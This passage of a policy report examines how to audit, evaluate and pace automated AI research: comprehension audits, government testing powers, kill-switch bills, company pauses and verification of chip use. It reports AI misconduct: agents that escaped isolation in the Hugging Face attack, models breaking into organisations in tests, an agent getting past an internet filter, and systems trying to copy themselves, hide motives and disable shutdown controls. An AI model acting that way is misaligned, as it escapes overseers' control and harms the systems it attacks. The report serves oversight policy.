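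5. The company fixes whatever the auditors found, or appeals to a review board.
6. The auditors look for patterns across many audits and recommend changes.

The meeting resembles a thesis defence and might last up to 90 minutes. Staff may use AI to find and display files, but not to answer questions. A contribution may include the work of hundreds of agents, and whoever directed them and accepted the results has to answer for all of it.

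At least one person must thoroughly understand each part of the design, how the software behaves, and why the team made its choices. The team also needs to understand its results well. Nobody has to explain why a neural network behaves as it does, because researchers in the field often can't.

The auditors then give a pass, a conditional pass or a failure. A single critical gap or a pattern of weak understanding in an important area is enough for a failure. Suppose agents have rewritten the filter that selects training data, and the next test model scores higher. The team would probably fail if it could show the scores but nobody knew why the filter now discards a whole class of documents.

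After a failure, the company must pause the release of every system that depends on the work, even for internal use, until the team can explain the failure. The pause normally continues during an appeal. If a unit keeps failing, the company suspends that unit's authority to release anything and withdraws the affected releases.

The auditors don't need to examine much of the research to notice a general loss of understanding. If a share f of contributions would fail, the chance that n randomly chosen audits include at least one failure is

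1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

With a quarter of contributions failing, 17 audits have a 99% chance of catching at least one. With 5% failing, the chance falls to 58%, and the auditors would need 90 audits to get back to 99%. (The formula assumes that failures are independent, which they may not be if one overworked team produces most of them.)

The number of audits needed doesn't depend on the total amount of research. If agents produce ten times as much next year, 17 audits will still be enough, whereas reviewing everything would take ten times as long. But the method is suited to finding widespread problems, and it would very likely miss one sabotaged experiment among five thousand.

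Nobody has tried a comprehension audit at a frontier company. The pilot that Bodkin and colleagues propose would not require the company to stop anything. The grading rules are immature, so two auditors could easily disagree about which gaps are critical. The auditors need about as much expertise as the people they question, and time to learn a company's private systems. They may use AI to prepare, and could end up relying on it just as the researchers do.

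Staff turnover is another difficulty. Bodkin and colleagues would give a team about two months to relearn an important system after its expert leaves, which is a long time if agents are rewriting the system every week. Understanding an experiment also doesn't make it safe. Even so, unlike the companies' published metrics, the comprehension audit includes a result that stops the work.

### Should an evaluator be able to block a model?

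A government body can test models using classified knowledge of weapons and cyberattacks that no private auditor has. CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute already test some models before release, with the companies' agreement. The developers disagree about what should happen when a model does badly.

OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal law on June 2, 2026. *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (Khan, 2026) examines it provision by provision. The blueprint would require a CAISI evaluation before release, but CAISI couldn't block the release, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed a deadline. Anthropic's framework, published eight days later, would let the government block or reverse the deployment of a model that failed testing. The Decoder reports that Amodei wants qualified third parties to test for four risks, including automated research.

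| Proposal | Who tests | Can the government stop a model? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | CAISI before release; a private auditor every year | No, and the company need not wait past the deadline |
| Anthropic | Qualified third parties | Yes, it can block a model or withdraw it |
| ARI | Government examiners, perhaps with private help later | Yes, including internal use and development |

Testing a model has some value even if the evaluator cannot block its release. The government would learn what the model can do and could warn the operators of power grids or banks. A company might also hesitate to release a model that CAISI had just criticised. But competition is strongest at the moment of release, and an evaluator that can only advise relies on the company to give up revenue voluntarily.

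One argument against blocking is that governments could abuse the power. Chan and colleagues warn that a badly designed power could let a government slow down every company except its favourite. ARI claims that the Trump administration is already regularly preventing releases on unspecified criteria. If so, the practical choice may be whether to put legal limits on that power. ARI proposes an emergency order that would lapse after 72 hours unless the government asked a court to extend it. The court would need substantial evidence of present or imminent severe harm.

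The other problem is measurement. Khan points out that researchers haven't agreed on how to evaluate even cyber and biological capabilities, and have no accepted measure of recursive self-improvement or loss of control. METR and Anthropic spent months arguing over whether one company had doubled its pace. An agency that had to pass or fail a model on such evidence would often be guessing, and a company whose model failed would sue.

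Anthropic's comparison with aircraft certification is also awkward because the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) let Boeing do much of the certification of the 737 MAX itself, and two of the planes crashed. Brundage and colleagues take this as a warning about self-certification and excessive deference. OpenAI's plan has a related weakness, because CAISI would develop its methods with the companies it would test.

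For automated research, though, when the government tests a model probably matters more than whether it can block the model's release. A model tested just before release may already have spent months working on its successor, and it could continue that work even if its release were blocked. ARI's rules would cover internal use from the start. Chan and colleagues suggest considering an independent evaluation before a company deploys a model internally.

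### Does CAISI have the capacity?

OpenAI's plan lets a company release its model if CAISI doesn't finish testing it in time, so the strength of the testing requirement depends on how fast CAISI works. Suppose that five developers each release six frontier models a year, and that CAISI has three teams that each need six weeks per model. The teams can test 26 of the 30 models. If AI research speeds up and the companies release 60 models a year, more than half will be released before CAISI finishes testing them.

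In the 2024 budget, Congress set aside no more than $10 million for CAISI's predecessor, the US AI Safety Institute. IFP wants CAISI to get at least $84 million a year and has recommended a staff of 184. That is about $457,000 per person, which would also have to cover computing power and outside contracts. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank close to President Trump, has suggested $50 million to $100 million, so a larger budget has support on the right as well.

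IFP calls its figure a minimum and thinks CAISI's independence and working methods matter more than its size. It wants the agency to have a direct line to a senior official in the White House or the cabinet, and to station staff inside the companies. If 60 of the 184 staff were divided evenly among five companies, each company would have 12. That is a small team compared with the thousands of people a frontier developer employs, but far larger than most outside evaluators could send.

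IFP also proposes letting CAISI pay for safety work at the companies, for example by subsidising computing power for their alignment teams. This could speed up useful research, but it would also give CAISI a reason to report that the research it had paid for was going well. It would therefore be better to keep the staff who hand out the money separate from the staff who do the testing.

The experts disagree about whether the government should do most of this work. Brundage and colleagues prefer private auditors under public supervision, because governments struggle to hire specialists and keep up with the technology. They also don't want one institution to control all oversight. Khan notes that with only about five frontier developers, a government team could be faster and more independent than a private industry built from scratch. ARI would start with the government because it thinks no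 healthy private market exists today. Starting with the government looks right for now, but it depends on Congress funding the work.

### What exists at the end of 2026

Practice is well behind all of these plans. When Brundage and colleagues surveyed it in December 2025, most evaluators had the same access to models as any customer. They tested a model once and rarely got to check later updates. The contracts were confidential, and some companies didn't name their evaluators. One of the few level 1 audits was METR's review of an Anthropic report on the risk of sabotage by its models.

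In September 2026 Anthropic promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company, and OpenAI said it would do the same. Bodkin and colleagues call the promised access "employee-like", the kind of access the NRC's inspectors have. Anthropic also wants the government to make this access compulsory. Until the government does, evaluators can stay only as long as the company keeps its promise. Neither company promised to let evaluators test whether its staff understand their own research.

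On September 29, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House. According to the Associated Press, it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. An auditor for every signatory would be a real change, because the two September pledges cover only Anthropic and OpenAI. But the accord is voluntary, so nobody can take a company to court for hiring a weak auditor or for ignoring what a good auditor finds.

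State law could force companies to accept outside checks. Illinois, which was considering annual outside audits in 2025, has since passed a frontier safety law, SB 315. OpenAI's blueprint treats SB 315 and the California and New York laws as the basis for a federal law that would require large developers to hire an independent auditor every year. Khan points out that the auditor would check whether a developer was following its own framework, but not whether its public report was complete or whether it had redacted too much.

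Two California bills introduced in 2025 approached the problem differently. SB 813, as introduced, would have let state-approved private organisations certify AI models, and developers with a certificate would have gained a defence against some lawsuits. This would have given developers a reason to seek an audit, but they would naturally look for the most lenient certifier. Brundage and colleagues warn that broad legal protection in exchange for a shallow audit would leave almost everyone worse off. AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency, which would also have taken complaints about them. Neither bill, as introduced, would have required a frontier developer to undergo an audit.

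### Can anyone trust the auditors?

Auditors who depend on the companies they examine may go easy on them. Auditors approved the books of Enron, an American energy company, until shortly before it collapsed in 2001. Examiners who work alongside the people they inspect may also become lenient. In 2014 the press published recordings that Carmen Segarra had secretly made while the Federal Reserve Bank of New York had her stationed at Goldman Sachs as an examiner. The recordings appeared to show her colleagues avoiding confrontation with Goldman. The New York Fed, which had since dismissed her, rejected her account.

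Brundage and colleagues propose the usual protections. Lead auditors could not own shares in the company, people would have to wait before moving between the auditor and the company, and a public body would inspect the auditors' work. In other fields, rules often treat an auditor's independence as threatened if one client provides more than 10% or 15% of its income. That limit is hard to apply here, because an auditor that worked only for five frontier developers, and equally for each, would get 20% of its income from each. It would be more effective to stop companies from choosing and paying their auditors, and Brundage and colleagues require someone other than the company to pay from level 3 upwards. ARI's plan would eventually have each company choose one auditor for each risk and the government assign another, so that a lenient report would stand out.

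Independence rules worsen the shortage of qualified people, because many of those who understand frontier training work for the companies or own shares in them. Brundage and colleagues would let former employees do narrow technical jobs under an independent lead auditor, and train academics, who have many of the right skills and could use the extra income. This would help more with testing models than with embedded work, because a professor who comes in one day a week can't follow a company's research as it happens.

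Companies also worry about security. At least two frontier developers have already had research secrets stolen, and every outsider who can read the code is another person a spy could recruit or blackmail. Auditors can reduce this risk by working on company premises, using monitored computers, and dividing the secrets so that nobody sees everything. Anthropic and Britain's AI Security Institute have also tested a system that lets an evaluator examine a model without seeing the company's secrets or revealing the evaluator's questions to the company, though only on small models outside normal operations. A dozen careful auditors probably add little risk at a company where thousands of people already have access, but a single firm that audited all five developers would be a much more attractive target for spies.

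The hardest objection to answer is that a weak audit could be worse than none, because people would stop worrying. Nuclear Regulatory Commission inspectors were working at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio while acid ate a football-sized hole in the reactor's steel lid. Workers found it in 2002, when only a thin lining still held back the pressure. The public tends to think an audit guarantees nothing is wrong, while auditors promise much less. Brundage and colleagues would have every report state its level and list what the auditor didn't examine. That would help regulators and insurers, but most people will hear only that the company passed.

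The owner of Davis-Besse later admitted that its employees had given the NRC false information, and paid $28 million. Lying to a federal inspector is a crime, but an AI company that misled an evaluator it had invited in would not necessarily have broken any law.

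## Could automated research be slowed if warning signs appeared?

An auditor's warning is of little use if nobody can slow the research. Governments have to decide whether to build the ability to slow it, and can decide later whether to use that ability. Building it means agreeing on thresholds, writing legal powers and developing equipment that shows what a data centre is doing. Without these preparations, a government might find in an emergency that it could only plead with companies or shut down whole data centres.

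"Pacing", the usual term for a deliberate slowdown, means limiting how fast companies scale up automated research, typically only after it crosses a threshold.

### What the letter and the essay ask for

On July 28, 2026, employees of frontier AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier", a statement asking the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing automated AI development. It doesn't ask anyone to slow down yet. The employees argue that society may need a way to buy time, that competition discourages any company or country from slowing down alone, and that nobody has the tools to slow all frontier developers together.

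akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, saved a copy of the list that day. It had 1,134 signatories, almost a quarter of them anonymous, and IFP later put the total above 1,300. Communicate Online's *AI leaders urge US government to prepare safeguards as automation accelerates* names some of the senior ones, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and the Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark. OpenAI also endorsed the letter as a company, in a statement quoted by thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*.

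The letter doesn't specify which research to slow, by how much, on what evidence or on whose orders. Its supporters also disagree on what pacing means. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when AI systems above a set level of capability appear, which would let a company automate all its research as long as the resulting models stayed below that level. IFP defines it as limiting particular research activities, which would let a company build a model of any capability as long as it avoided those activities.

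In September, Amodei went further than the letter in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), saying that companies must slow down now. His reasons were that AI had begun to drive its own progress around the summer and that the Hugging Face attack had shown what a swarm of misaligned agents might do. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a similar but more capable swarm could take over the entire internet with a botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is one executive's forecast, and it assumes that misalignment stays just as bad while capabilities improve.

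Amodei thinks a slowdown made little sense in 2023, because researchers could learn little about alignment from the weak models they had. He now expects an extra year or two to reduce the risk greatly. If he is right, a slowdown would now be worthwhile because researchers could use the extra time to learn.

The essay proposes embedded evaluators first, then common safety standards and limits on the rate of progress among companies in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. The limits could conflict with competition law, which generally forbids rivals to agree to hold back their products, and Amodei accepts that some useful forms of coordination would need government support. In a September letter published by the New York State Assembly (2026), the lead lawmakers behind three state safety laws urged the companies to coordinate anyway, though state legislators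 can't exempt anyone from federal competition law.

In Scientific American's *Anthropic warns AI could soon start improving itself. Critics aren’t convinced*, the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa says he doesn't see the cause for concern. He thinks the growing share of code that AI writes shows only that the technology is helpful.

### From a warning to a slowdown

Under IFP's version of pacing, the government identifies the automated research activities that are likely to pose severe risks and sets thresholds for them. If a company exceeds a threshold, the government gives it incentives to move computing power and staff elsewhere, for example to safety research, society's defences, or wider use of existing AI.

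IFP wants CAISI to write guidelines for this in advance, covering the thresholds, the human oversight each kind of research needs, and ways to keep companies commercially viable while they move resources. IFP doesn't think the evidence justifies a slowdown yet. It points out that paced research could still be much faster than today's, since the aim would be to prevent jumps as large as Claude Mythos from happening every week or every day.

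Suppose, for example, that the rules cover experiments that agents start without a person approving each one. A company would cross the threshold when these experiments use more than half of its research chips and its models improve at more than twice the normal pace.

| Stage | What happens | Where it could fail |
|---|---|---|
| Indicator | The company reports that these experiments use 40,000 of its 70,000 research chips, and that progress is 2.3 times the normal pace | Staff approve experiments without reading them, which takes those experiments out of the count |
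| Threshold | Both figures are over the limit | The true pace could be anywhere from 1.7 to 3, so the company disputes the breach |
| Decision | CAISI confirms the breach within 30 days, and the commerce secretary orders a reallocation | The secretary has no legal power to do so, or fears helping a foreign rival |
| Reallocation | 12,000 chips move to safety research and 8,000 to serving customers | The company relabels its capability research as safety research |
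| Resumption | The chips move back once monitors catch 95% of staged sabotage | Nobody agreed on this condition beforehand, so the slowdown drags on or ends too early |

Even if every stage works, the effect is hard to predict. The company now has 50,000 chips for improving capabilities instead of 70,000, a cut of 29%. If research effort falls in proportion, then with a λ of 1 in Chan and colleagues' equation, the pace drops from 2.3 to about 1.6 times normal. With a λ of 0.5, it drops only to 1.9, barely under the limit. To choose the size of the cut, the government would need to know λ, which is one of the most uncertain numbers in the field.

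Resources diverted from automated research can also end up speeding it up. Research on making agents follow instructions is safety work, but it also makes them better research assistants. IFP sees wider use as a benefit in itself, and it may be right, but serving more customers also brings in revenue, which buys more chips and could speed up research the next year.

The last stage may be the hardest to agree on. *Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) describes a working group that met in October 2026, at an event run by the safety nonprofit FAR.AI, to list the conditions under which recursive self-improvement should go ahead. The conditions ranged from fixing software vulnerabilities to making sure that AI wouldn't take over the universe with space probes. Conitzer, a game theorist who joined the group, thinks the participants disagreed because they were imagining different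 outcomes. Some pictured a better version of today's AI, some AI that runs factories, and others AI whose reasoning people couldn't follow at all.

### Which tools could do the slowing?

One option is to require approval before a company trains a new model. In November, Amodei's *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) set out five principles for a federal law, which Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) describes in detail. Companies would have to assess risks when they start training a frontier model and again when they start using it internally. The authorities could stop the training or the internal use if the company's safeguards didn't match the model's abilities.

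Amodei also wants companies to wait 60 to 90 days before using a much more capable model to help improve its successors, and would let the regulator extend the wait. Anthropic is trying a 14-day wait that starts when training ends. During that time, the company can use the model for security and safety research if it has confirmed that internal use is safe.

Such a wait would slow research only a little today, but much more if research accelerated. In this table, each generation of models takes a certain amount of research time plus the wait.

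| Research time per generation | Generations a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 75-day wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| 120 days | 3.0 | 2.7 | 1.9 |
| 30 days | 12 | 8.3 | 3.5 |
| 7 days | 52 | 17 | 4.5 |

With a 75-day wait, a company could complete at most about five generations a year, however fast its agents worked. The wait sets a minimum "generation time", which in Ord's proof prevents doublings from accumulating without limit. The real slowdown would be smaller than the table suggests because the company could keep working with its older models. It could also fit more improvement into each generation, or split one big improvement into updates too small to trigger the wait.

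A cap on capability gains would limit progress more directly. Suppose a law allowed models to improve by up to ten points on Epoch AI's index every six months, compared with a recent pace of about seven. A company doesn't know exactly how capable a model will be until it has trained it. If the model turned out to be 15 points better, the company would already have it, and the cap could only restrict its use. A cap on computing power is easier to apply in advance, but it doesn't limit gains from better algorithms. If algorithmic efficiency keeps tripling each year, a company with a fixed number of chips could still triple its effective compute annually.

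Data centres are the most visible target because a building that uses as much electricity as a city is hard to hide. Regulators could require operators to report how they use their chips. The *Artificial Intelligence Data Center Moratorium Act* (2026), drafted in March for Senator Bernie Sanders, takes a cruder approach. It would stop the construction of new data centres until Congress passed a law to protect the public from AI. Under the Act, existing centres could continue automated research, while hospitals and businesses competed for the remaining capacity.

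Isolated test environments let research continue while limiting the damage agents can do. Mynavi News reports that Anthropic has begun to require clusters with tightly restricted access for training and running its most sensitive models. In the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's agents had started in an isolated environment, so relying on isolation alone is risky.

For emergencies, Representatives Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) on July 23, two days after OpenAI admitted its part in the attack. A House draft is dated July 13, so work on the bill began before the public knew of the incident. According to Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill*, developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue from a powerful model would have to keep the ability to throttle,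 suspend or shut it down. The Department of Homeland Security could order them to use that ability, and refusing would carry fines of up to $20 million a day. Refusing for 30 days could cost up to $600 million, which is 3% of annual revenue for a company that brings in $20 billion a year.

Summaries of the bill differ on when the department could act. Tom's Hardware says it could act when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. The Office of Rep. Ted Lieu's *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI 'kill switch' bill following OpenAI cyber incident* (2026) refers to systems that could cause such harm, which would let the department act earlier. Either way, the power is meant for dangerous models, so a company whose research was merely going too fast might never trigger it. The switch might also fail. Semafor points out that AI systems have already tried to copy themselves, hide their motives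 and disable shutdown controls. Like the other bills in Congress, this one will expire in January if it hasn't passed.

### What happened when companies paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both stopped some of their work in 2026, though no law required them to. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September, gives the dates of the company's summer pause.

| Pause | What came before it | What stopped | How long |
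|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer | The Hugging Face attack | Reinforcement learning to prepare its latest models for release, and its largest planned run of that kind | Two weeks for the first; the large run began on August 28 |
| Anthropic, August | Its models broke into three organisations during tests | Hacking tests by outsiders, and riskier reinforcement learning | Several weeks for the training |
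| OpenAI, September | An agent in training got past an internet filter and contacted an outside chatbot | Other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models | Until OpenAI was confident in new safeguards |
| Anthropic, November | No incident, according to Amodei | Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, until January |

(Reinforcement learning trains a model by rewarding successful attempts at tasks. Pretraining is the long first stage, in which the model learns from huge amounts of data.)

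News reports differ on what triggered OpenAI's September pause. The Press Trust of India linked it to the internet filter, while the Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In July, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called the Hugging Face attack the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026).

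These episodes show that a frontier company can stop a large training run for weeks and survive. Anthropic also seems to have used the time for security and safety work. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* reports that the company found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. It has moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work, mostly from the teams that train and run its models, and is moving more than 100 others. Its shares were up about 8% early on the day Amodei announced the delay, though one morning's trading is weak evidence of what a delay costs.

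The pauses are poor evidence that companies could slow automated research for long. Each company chose what to stop and when to start again. Three of the four pauses followed security failures, which are easier to recognise than a gradual acceleration. Nobody has published an estimate of how much the pauses slowed progress, and the effect may have been small. Anthropic, for example, is continuing small-scale research during its delay, and six more weeks of experiments could make the January training run better than the November one would have been.

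Anthropic recently paused the general release of new frontier models. In Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Elon Musk says that research itself is unlikely to slow but that other companies could also withhold new capabilities from the public. That would prevent some misuse but wouldn't slow research inside the companies.

### Is it a prisoner's dilemma?

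People who doubt that companies will slow down often compare the situation to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each side does better by going ahead whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. Conitzer tested the comparison with a simple game. Two players, who could be companies or countries, each decide whether to start recursive self-improvement. Starting brings a player a benefit of 1. Each project also does expected damage of r to both players, whoever started it. If the damage from two projects adds up, player A's payoffs are:

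| | B starts | B holds back |
|---|---|---|
| A starts | 1 − 2r | 1 − r |
| A holds back | −r | 0 |

B's payoffs are the same with the roles reversed. Whatever B does, A gains 1 − r by starting, so A should start whenever r is below 1. But if both start, each gets 1 − 2r, which is less than the 0 each gets if neither starts when r is above 1/2. The game is therefore a prisoner's dilemma only when r is between 1/2 and 1.

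| Value of r | Each player's best choice | Each player's payoff if both start |
|---|---|---|
| 1/4 | Start | 1/2 |
| 3/4 | Start | −1/2 |
| 3/2 | Hold back | −2 |

At 1/4, both players start and end up better off than if neither had, while at 3/4 they both start and end up worse off. At 3/2, even a player who cares nothing about the other has reason not to start, because the damage to that player alone exceeds the benefit.

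The result changes if a second project adds no danger, perhaps because self-improving AI either always escapes control or never does. If both players start, each then gets 1 − r. With r at 3/2, A gets −1/2 by joining a rival who has already started and −3/2 by holding back, so A joins. If the rival holds back, A does better to hold back too. Both starting and both holding back are therefore stable, and the players can end up in the worse outcome, where both start, because each expects the other to.

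Conitzer compares this to two neighbours in a house that may be extremely flammable. Either one's candles could burn the house down, so a neighbour who expects the other to light candles may as well enjoy some too. He suggests that AI companies could end up in the same position out of habit, because pushing ahead used to be fairly safe.

He thinks the truth is somewhere between the two versions. If r is 3/2, the outcome where both players start remains stable as long as the second project adds less than two-thirds as much damage as the first.

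In a prisoner's dilemma, a promise to hold back is worthless without enforcement, because each side gains by breaking it. Neither side in the flammable house wants to break the promise, and each only needs good evidence that the other will keep it. If r is high and the damage adds up, companies mainly need to be convinced of the danger.

Real companies also disagree about r. Suppose a cautious company estimates it at 3/2, its rival estimates it at 1/4, and a second company starting would add no further damage. The rival will start regardless, so the cautious company will start too, even though it believes both are making a terrible mistake. This is close to Anthropic's argument for dropping its pledge to pause.

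The game has no estimate of r, and it reduces years of decisions to a single one. Companies can watch each other and respond, which gives them more chances to cooperate. *Coordinated Pausing*, a 2023 paper by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, proposes one way to do so. A developer whose model failed a test for dangerous capabilities would pause and tell the others, who would pause related work until they had adequate safeguards. In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 93% agreed that developers should pause if they found sufficiently dangerous capabilities. But an agreement like this works only if each company can tell whether the others have stopped.

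### How could rivals check each other?

Suppose the United States and China agreed that nobody would train a model with more than a set amount of computing. Each country would first declare its data centres and chips. The other would look for undeclared ones, using satellite and infrared images, chip sales records, and spies. Each would then have to check that the other's declared chips were being used within the limit, without learning the other's secrets.

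*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), by Mauricio Baker, Gabriel Kulp and colleagues, describes six largely independent ways to check compliance with such agreements. One relies on security features built into AI chips, two on separate monitoring devices attached to the chips, and three on people, for example through whistleblower programmes. With several methods, none has to be perfect. If three independent checks each missed a violation 30% of the time, all three would miss it less than 3% of the time.

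IFP describes four technologies that could show what chips are doing.

| Method | How it works | A likely weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Metering | Devices record signals such as power use and infer the type of work | Research agents and customer chatbots may look alike |
| Chip features | Secure hardware confirms claims about how someone has used the chip | The owner has the chip and can try to tamper with it |
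| Spot checks | A system reruns a small sample of the work to see if it matches the declaration | It can't check work on undeclared chips |
| AI inspectors | A trusted AI system examines secret records and gives a minimal answer, and then its memory is wiped | Both sides have to trust the same AI system |

Metering's weakness is especially serious for automated research. To enforce a limit on training, inspectors only need to recognise a training run. But research agents are trained models in use, like the models that serve customers, and IFP's plan would restrict research use while encouraging customer use. To tell the two apart, inspectors would need to know what the models were working on.

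None of these technologies is mature, and even by optimistic counts barely 50 people worldwide work on them. IFP expects that governments wanting a reliable international agreement today would have to use large-scale inspections or shut down data centres. Baker and colleagues find that some of the necessary technology doesn't exist yet or hasn't been tested against serious attempts to cheat it. The problem is easier within one country, because a government can threaten companies with legal action.

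IFP wants CAISI and industry to set up a consortium to develop the missing technology. A single rack of AI hardware can cost more than $3 million, and a good prototyping cluster might cost tens of millions. IFP also suggests a competition in which teams sign mock agreements about how they will use small clusters, then win prizes for breaking the agreements undetected. This would be a cheap way to find flaws before a real rival did. One precedent is Project Vela, an American research programme that developed ways to check Soviet compliance with the 1963 treaty banning most nuclear tests.

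### The United States, China and calls for a halt

The American and Chinese governments have shown much less interest in slowing down than some of the companies. *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* reports that President Trump rejected Amodei's September proposal, saying "whoever wins AI wins". The Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the proposal an attempt to hold back China's AI and preserve American dominance. Amodei had given China grounds for suspicion. The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development* reports that he argued a slowdown must not let Beijing overtake the United States, and that he supported restrictions on selling China advanced chips.

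Later that month, after Trump met President Xi Jinping, the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents and to hold a dialogue on advanced AI. The channel could help prevent a panic if agents from one country attacked systems in the other, but it doesn't limit anyone's research. IFP wants the United States to use the dialogue to draft joint guidelines for rapid capability growth and prepare ways to verify them.

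The main argument against slowing down is that a rival would take the lead. IFP estimates that Chinese models have historically been about eight months behind the frontier. If an American company with an eight-month lead slowed to half the normal pace while a Chinese rival continued at the normal pace, the lead would last 16 months. If the rival instead automated its research and doubled its pace, the lead would last a little over five months. But if the American company only slowed from twice the normal pace to the normal pace, and the rival stayed at the normal pace, the lead wouldn't shrink at all. The danger therefore depends on how far the leader slows and whether its rivals are accelerating.

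The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an AI safety group in California, thinks careful pacing isn't enough. It doesn't expect developers to work out how to align superintelligent AI before they build it, so it wants an international halt led by the United States and China. Its proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, a hundredth of the threshold in California's law. It would also track AI chips and prohibit research that brings superintelligence closer, but people could keep using today's safe applications.

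A halt would avoid disputes over whether progress had sped up 1.9 times or 2 times. But it would need much more intrusive verification than pacing would, since a ban on research has to cover work that needs only a few chips and a good idea. MIRI concedes that the political will for a halt doesn't exist. A country that halted alone would give up its lead without stopping the research elsewhere.

Amodei calls a pause infeasible and undesirable. He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, expects great benefits from it, and believes companies can build it safely. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks Amodei understates the American lead, and wants him to say whether he would support an indefinite pause that every relevant party joined. If China is his real objection, better verification could one day remove it. If he would still refuse such a pause,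 the disagreement is about whether anyone knows how to build these systems safely, which monitoring can't settle.

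## What does acting early cost, and how can the cost be limited?

Some people who think a slowdown may one day be necessary still oppose preparing for it by law, because early rules have drawbacks. They can delay useful technology, rely on the wrong measurements, protect big companies from competition, or give a government powers it later abuses. How serious these drawbacks are depends heavily on the rule.

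### What could go wrong

Suppose faster AI research would lead to a drug that saves 50,000 lives a year. If a rule delays the drug by six months, about 25,000 people die who would have lived. Nobody can say who they are, so a regulator will hear much less about them than about the victims of an accident.

But many early measures would cause little or no delay. A company can file a report, for example, without stopping an experiment. Moving too fast can also delay benefits. In 1999, 18-year-old Jesse Gelsinger died in a gene therapy trial at the University of Pennsylvania. Regulators halted the university's trials, and the field took years to recover.

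Lawmakers can also tie a rule to the wrong measure. In October 2023 President Biden ordered developers to report on models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. The European Union set its threshold at 10²⁵, and California and New York adopted Biden's figure even though President Trump had revoked the order. Training compute was easy to count, and in 2023 it was a fairly good guide to what a model could do.

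Training compute soon became a worse measure of a model's capabilities, because companies learned to improve models after the main training run and to get better answers by letting them work longer on each problem. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its V3 model with about 3 × 10²⁴ operations, less than a third of the European threshold. In January 2025 it released a reasoning model built on V3 that performed nearly as well as OpenAI's o1.

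Better algorithms also weaken a fixed compute threshold. If algorithmic efficiency triples every year, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take about 1.1 × 10²⁵ in two years. Training compute also doesn't show how many copies of a model a company runs to automate research. *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, 2025) proposes regulating large developers as a whole instead of particular models or uses. A company that spent billions on AI research would then stay covered however it trained its models.

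Another worry, which *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) attributes to critics of a slowdown, is that government intervention will mainly benefit established firms. A $500,000 audit, which is within the range Brundage and colleagues give for the most basic kind, would cost 0.0025% of annual revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion and 10% for a start-up that takes in $5 million. Exempting small companies deals with most of this problem, as long as the exemption doesn't depend on revenue alone.

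A government could also turn new powers against companies it dislikes. In 2026 the US Department of Defense designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" during a dispute about military uses of AI, including autonomous weapons. A federal court granted Anthropic a preliminary injunction, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*. The department didn't need an AI safety law to do this, so companies face this risk even if Congress passes none. But a licensing office would make such treatment easier, because officials could punish a company by delaying its application.

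Rules that bind only some developers put those developers at a disadvantage. Fist and colleagues warn that without an international agreement, regulation could put American companies behind Chinese ones. How much this matters depends on how much a rule slows research. A company would lose about nine hours of progress a year under a reporting duty that slowed its research by 0.1%, and six months under a rule that halved its speed.

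The last danger is a false alarm, which may lead people who remember it to ignore the next warning. In 1976 the US government vaccinated more than 40 million people against a swine flu that never became a pandemic, and stopped when some of them developed a rare form of paralysis. In a milder case, OpenAI held back the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, for about nine months in 2019 because it feared misuse, then released it after finding no strong evidence of any.

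Officials can limit the damage by saying how likely the danger is. If they give it a 10% chance, the warning can be right even if the danger never arrives, since nine times out of ten it won't. They can also choose measures that would be useful anyway. The 1976 swine flu vaccine had no other use, but better disease surveillance would have helped with other diseases.

### Ball's case against early standards

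Dean Ball wrote in Hyperdimensional in February 2026 that the effects of automated AI research are uncertain. In what he calls the bearish case, noticeably better models appear every one or two months instead of every three or four. In the most bullish case, something like superintelligence arrives between a few months and two years after automation begins in earnest. He thinks both are possible, but something in between is most likely. He doesn't think governments should ignore the subject, because even the bearish case has serious consequences.

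He objects to mandatory standards. He doubts that officials could write good ones for safety, security or the testing of AI systems engineered by other AI systems, and thinks an attempt would probably make companies' practices worse. He also expects advanced AI to change what standards can achieve and what people want from them, so a standard written in early 2026 might be obsolete before it did any good. He concludes that the best option is to trust the companies, but not blindly.

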